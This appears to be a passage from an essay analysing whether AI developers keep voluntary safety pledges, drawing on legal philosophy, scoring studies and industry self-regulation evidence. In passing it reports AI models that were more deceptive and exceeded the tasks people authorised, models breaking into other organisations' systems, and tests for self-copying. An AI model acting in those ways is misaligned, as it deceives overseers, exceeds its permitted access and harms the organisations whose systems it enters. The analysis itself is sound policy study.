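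The case closely resembles the critics' example of the website that promised never to share private messages. It suggests that a company may change its rules for the future but can't use the change to exploit what people handed over under the old rules, a principle that lawyers could try to extend. An AI developer could reply that its readers handed over nothing comparable, which is true of most of them. It is less true of staff who gave the company several years of work, but they aren't the consumers this law protects.

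Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors can sue if its filings mislead them. This gives the company a new reason to describe its pledges accurately, and one way to do that is to promise less. According to Mowshowitz, under the registration statement, as in Amodei's September essay, Anthropic would act alone only on embedded evaluators. Google was less careful in 2004, when it put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus, but ABC News notes that those words were not legally binding. Investors are also poorly suited to enforce a pledge to pause, since they could recover only the money they lost, and a pause might lose them more.

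### What the law rests on

A sceptic can accept all of this and say that the law only moves the question of justification from the pledge to the statute. Arden must follow its framework because SB 53 requires it. SB 53 is law because California's legislature passed it, and the state constitution gives the legislature the power to pass laws. The constitution has an amendment clause, and Californians can amend that clause too. If a pledge needs further justification, a statute seems to need it as well. In *The Dilemma*, Suber describes three choices: an endless series of higher rules, a rule that nobody can change, or a rule that governs itself.

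Hart's answer is that every developed legal system rests on a practice among its officials, who share a *rule of recognition* for telling which other rules are law. In California, for example, judges treat what the legislature has properly enacted as law, unless it conflicts with a higher law. They use this rule, criticise colleagues who depart from it and regard it as a standard for all of them. No further law makes the rule of recognition valid. Hart thought it made no sense to call it valid or invalid, just as it made no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long when people had agreed to define the metre by it.

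To decide whether SB 53 is valid, we ask whether the legislature had the power to enact it. The rule of recognition is a good stopping point because we only need to ask whether officials in fact follow it, and we can find out by watching them.

In *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, Suber worries that this leads to a circle. If official practice shows what the rules are, and officials treat accepted rules as law, then there seems to be a rule that acceptance makes law, and this rule would have authority only because people accept it. He thinks the circle is harmless because some final authority must either justify itself or go unjustified, and he would rather that authority be a whole people's acceptance than the word of the first tyrant to seize it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was less content with such circles. He compared them to defending majority rule by saying that the majority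 wants it, and held that part of any constitutional theory must rest on political morality.

They are partly answering different questions. Hart wanted to explain what makes something law, and he denied that anyone is morally obliged to accept a legal system. His account therefore ends the regress of legal validity but does not end the regress of moral justification. He has a good answer if Arden's managers ask whether SB 53 is law, but not if they ask why they should obey it when they could afford the fine. For that, they would have to turn to a moral principle like Rawls's fairness or to their fear of the consequences.

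His answer also raises a doubt about Arden, because if a practice of officials can sustain a legal system, a practice of directors could in principle sustain K. If Arden's directors treated K as a standard, criticised one another for evading it and refused to count a hasty repeal as a repeal, K would be as real a rule as many laws. But the directors are also the people K restrains. They are few, they meet in private, and they may all want the same exception at the same time. The judges, prosecutors and legislators behind SB 53 are far more numerous, and most of them gain nothing when Arden trains a model.

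Those officials can still fail. California's attorney general may prefer not to sue a large local employer, and no rule of recognition will give them a motive to do so. The legislature may repeal SB 53. Zhang and colleagues think that overriding such state laws would generally take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order. Arden can lobby for either outcome, but it would have to persuade a majority of legislators, in public and over several months, whereas its own board can repeal C0 in one meeting.

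## Whether developers keep pledges that no one enforces

Laws such as SB 53 don't cover most of what AI developers have pledged. No official checks whether developers keep these uncovered pledges, and they face no fine if they don't. Some may keep them anyway. To find out, researchers have looked most closely at the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The White House commitments of 2023

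Seven companies made those commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had published by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the White House text, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own documents gave enough evidence that it had met the indicator.

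Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent in their abstract. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 percent. On the commitment to secure model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A longer version of the paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right. The commitment has three indicators and no company met all of them, so the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent.

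Companies tended to score well where they had other reasons to act. All 16 reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also helps sell it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, but half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of that half received their points without labelling anything.

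Scoring companies on public documents can underrate those that keep their practices secret and favor those that publicize them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, gets no points for guarding them. Suppose Arden does 24 of the 30 things scored and publishes evidence for half of them, while Brock does 18 and publishes evidence for them all. Arden would score 40 percent and Brock 60 percent.

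Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The vague wording of the commitments adds to the uncertainty. Two members of the team scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call that rate substantial agreement, though two scorers who awarded points by coin toss would have agreed on about 50 percent.

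Vague wording also lets a company comply without doing much. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* looked at the "bug bounties" that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid to outsiders who reported flaws. The bounties excluded jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a bounty with many such gaps arguably met the commitment. He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which one could consider a precursor to self-copying.

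Even perfect scores would not show that the commitments had changed companies' conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against about 45 percent for the eight that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Their figures offer some support for this. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, is not a member and scored 37 percent, below the average for the companies that signed later. If signing early had improved companies' conduct, one would expect it to have improved Inflection's too. But Inflection is only one company, and it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft after signing.

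### The Seoul pledge to publish a framework

The pledge that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each promised to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

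The timing of the frameworks suggests that this pledge had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit, so all three were willing to write one without the pledge. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in the eight days up to the opening of the Paris summit, which was the deadline, and they are unlikely to have chosen the same week for unrelated reasons. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and it took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

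The twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 all came from companies that had signed in Seoul. The other eight signatories had none that METR could compare. Several of the twelve set no conditions for halting deployment or development, the most demanding part of what the Seoul text called for. The deadline seems to have done more to get companies to publish frameworks than to get them to include those conditions.

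Independent graders have given companies' safety frameworks low marks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52 percent, so part of each company's shortfall came from omitting measures that a competitor had already agreed to take.

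The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded companies on their conduct as well as their documents in its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, and gave none better than a C+. Grades like these mostly measure how much a company has promised or how careful it is overall, so a developer could keep a weak pledge perfectly and still get a poor grade.

### Pledges that are expensive to keep

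A company that keeps an easy pledge might have behaved the same way without it. Keeping a difficult pledge is better evidence that the pledge influenced the company's behavior, although the company may have had other reasons for it.

In one early case, OpenAI seems to have put a launch date ahead of a pledge. Transformer relays a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week before releasing the model in May 2024. A whistleblower told the Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models before release, and it could say it had kept that promise because it did test GPT-4o. It also had the best record of all 16 companies on Wang and colleagues' measure.

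In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of internal safety tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its next model by weeks.

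It is hard to attribute this decision to a published pledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its strictest requirements to weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI research, not to a tendency to deceive. The framework does call for safeguards against misalignment once a model is capable enough, and OpenAI might have considered itself bound by that. But Jain cited a company standard, which OpenAI could have applied without having pledged anything.

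OpenAI's earlier conduct also makes it unlikely that the pledge led it to shelve the new model. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Some months after those warnings, its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The company's pledges on testing and cybersecurity were in force both when it dismissed the warnings and when it shelved the new model. By the time it shelved the model, however, the Hugging Face break-in had become public and OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit over it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A judgement made at the time, under heavy public pressure, fits this sequence better than loyalty to an old promise.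 The framework may still have helped by giving the company staff and tests that could find the problem.

Anthropic faced a more expensive choice in early 2026. Its agreement with the US defence department barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic still refused and went to court.

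It is unclear whose promise was at stake here, although Anthropic appears to have kept its word at great expense. Anthropic did not owe it to the department to keep the restrictions, because the department was the other party to the agreement and wanted them removed. The company had also published a usage policy with similar limits, but it could amend that policy and had already made exceptions for some government customers. Formally, it could easily have dropped the restrictions, but it kept them. Amodei publicly defended them mainly on their present merits, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

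In the same week, on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which it no longer believed in, although nobody was forcing it to. It kept the restrictions it still believed in, despite threats from its own government. Two decisions by one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that its current beliefs influenced its conduct more than its past promises did. Its public statements about its limits may still have mattered, since abandoning those limits under threat would plausibly have been humiliating. If so, the statements made it harder to back down, even though they were not the reason for the restrictions.

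### The joint pledges of late 2026

Developers took part in three more joint pledges or statements of principle between September and December 2026. The table compares them with the two older ones.

| Pledge | Who made it | Duties | Monitor | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | None | None |
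| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a framework by February 2025; hold back models with intolerable risks | No official one, though outside groups keep track | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, staff able to oversee them, outside audits and board review | The companies' own auditors and boards, with a White House task force following progress | None announced |
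| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None reported | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Contributors from several developers; accounts differ on whether anyone signed | Ten general principles, including human control | None | None |

The Accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the most specific of the three new pledges, although it fits on a single page. According to Duball, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff who oversee them enough authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review internal progress reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but announced no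 means of enforcement.

If the Accord is morally binding, the companies must owe it to someone. The natural candidate is the US government, which received the promise in public and could release the companies from it on the public's behalf. But Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI, so his administration may not press the companies very hard to keep their promise. Basu contrasts Amodei, who called the pact only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as done. The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for tougher rules.

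The title also raises the question of whether this is a joint commitment in Margaret Gilbert's sense, which no company could cancel alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of the developers "moving together as one". The companies' reaction to a lapse would be better evidence. If Meta failed to hire an auditor and Google complained that Meta had let Google down, the companies would be treating the Accord as something they owe one another. They would look more like six companies that had each made a promise to the president if only the White House or the press complained.

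A task force has since set deadlines for the Accord's general duties. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that it had adopted its charter. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

In December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

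These dates make the Accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, and a company will find it hard to pretend that it has an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the first deadline and wait years for a finding. The board meeting is only an aim. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them.

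Meeting the deadlines will also be better evidence of the Accord's effect at some companies than at others. Anthropic had evaluators from three outside organisations working inside the company by the end of November, so hiring an auditor in December will show little about the Accord's effect on it. Nvidia and Meta both scored zero for securing model weights on Wang and colleagues' measure. If either published serious security standards in January, after years of publishing little on the subject, it would be reasonable to give the Accord some of the credit.

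The Paris Call has more kinds of signatory but less detail. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that signed, and France and Canada among the countries. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It requires outside testing only "where appropriate" and does not define the phrase, so a signatory can skip a test and say it was not appropriate. The duty to share alerts about serious incidents is firmer and could help other developers that face the same danger.

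It is doubtful whether the Dumfries House Principles are a pledge. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text with participants in confidential talks. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), lists most of these companies only as having contributed to the work. It presents the principles as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices", with no intention of prescribing a system of regulation. In it, an OpenAI executive says that the company welcomes the principles but does not promise that it will follow them.

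The wording of the ten principles from King Charles's AI summit would make them hard to break, since every developer believes or at least claims that it already builds safe and honest AI. Under these principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must always stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). Other principles concern fulfilling work and wider access to education (Constantin, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The principles might still influence later rules, since Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies and its prime minister wants a global agreement on AI by November 2027.

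### Did the pledge make the difference?

A pledge changes conduct only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so researchers have to estimate it. They could compare companies that pledged with similar companies that didn't, both before and after the pledge. They could look for sudden activity around a deadline, like the six frameworks that appeared in one week. Or they could focus on duties that are expensive and hard for outsiders to see, since a company gains least from performing those for show.

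No study of AI developers seems to have made the first kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues measured conduct at a single point in time and did not claim to have found an effect. They ask companies to publish a report about six months after a pledge on what they did for each commitment and, especially, whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. Such reports would help, but companies would have a reason to exaggerate. A comparison group is also hard to find, because almost every leading Western developer signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges. Chinese developers that did not sign, such as DeepSeek, differ from the signers in too many other ways to serve as one.

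The chemical industry offers better evidence. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. At first it had no outside inspectors or penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrected for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. One possible reason is that membership reassured regulators and neighbours who would otherwise have pressed companies to do more.

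But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that Responsible Care greatly reduced accidents. Who bears the harm may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies are similar, unenforced pledges should work best against dangers that would also hurt the developer and least against harms that fall mainly on the public. Theft of model weights would hurt the developer, because the thief gets for free what the developer spent heavily to make. Some of the very low scores for weight security may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect.

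*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on outside auditors that is directly relevant to the Accord. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires many factories to have their pollution audited, and factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this for a random selection of factories. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat the measurements.

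Under the old arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment shows that the accuracy of audits depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor, and under the December deadlines each AI company hires its own. The audits in the experiment were compulsory, so it does not show that voluntary ones work.
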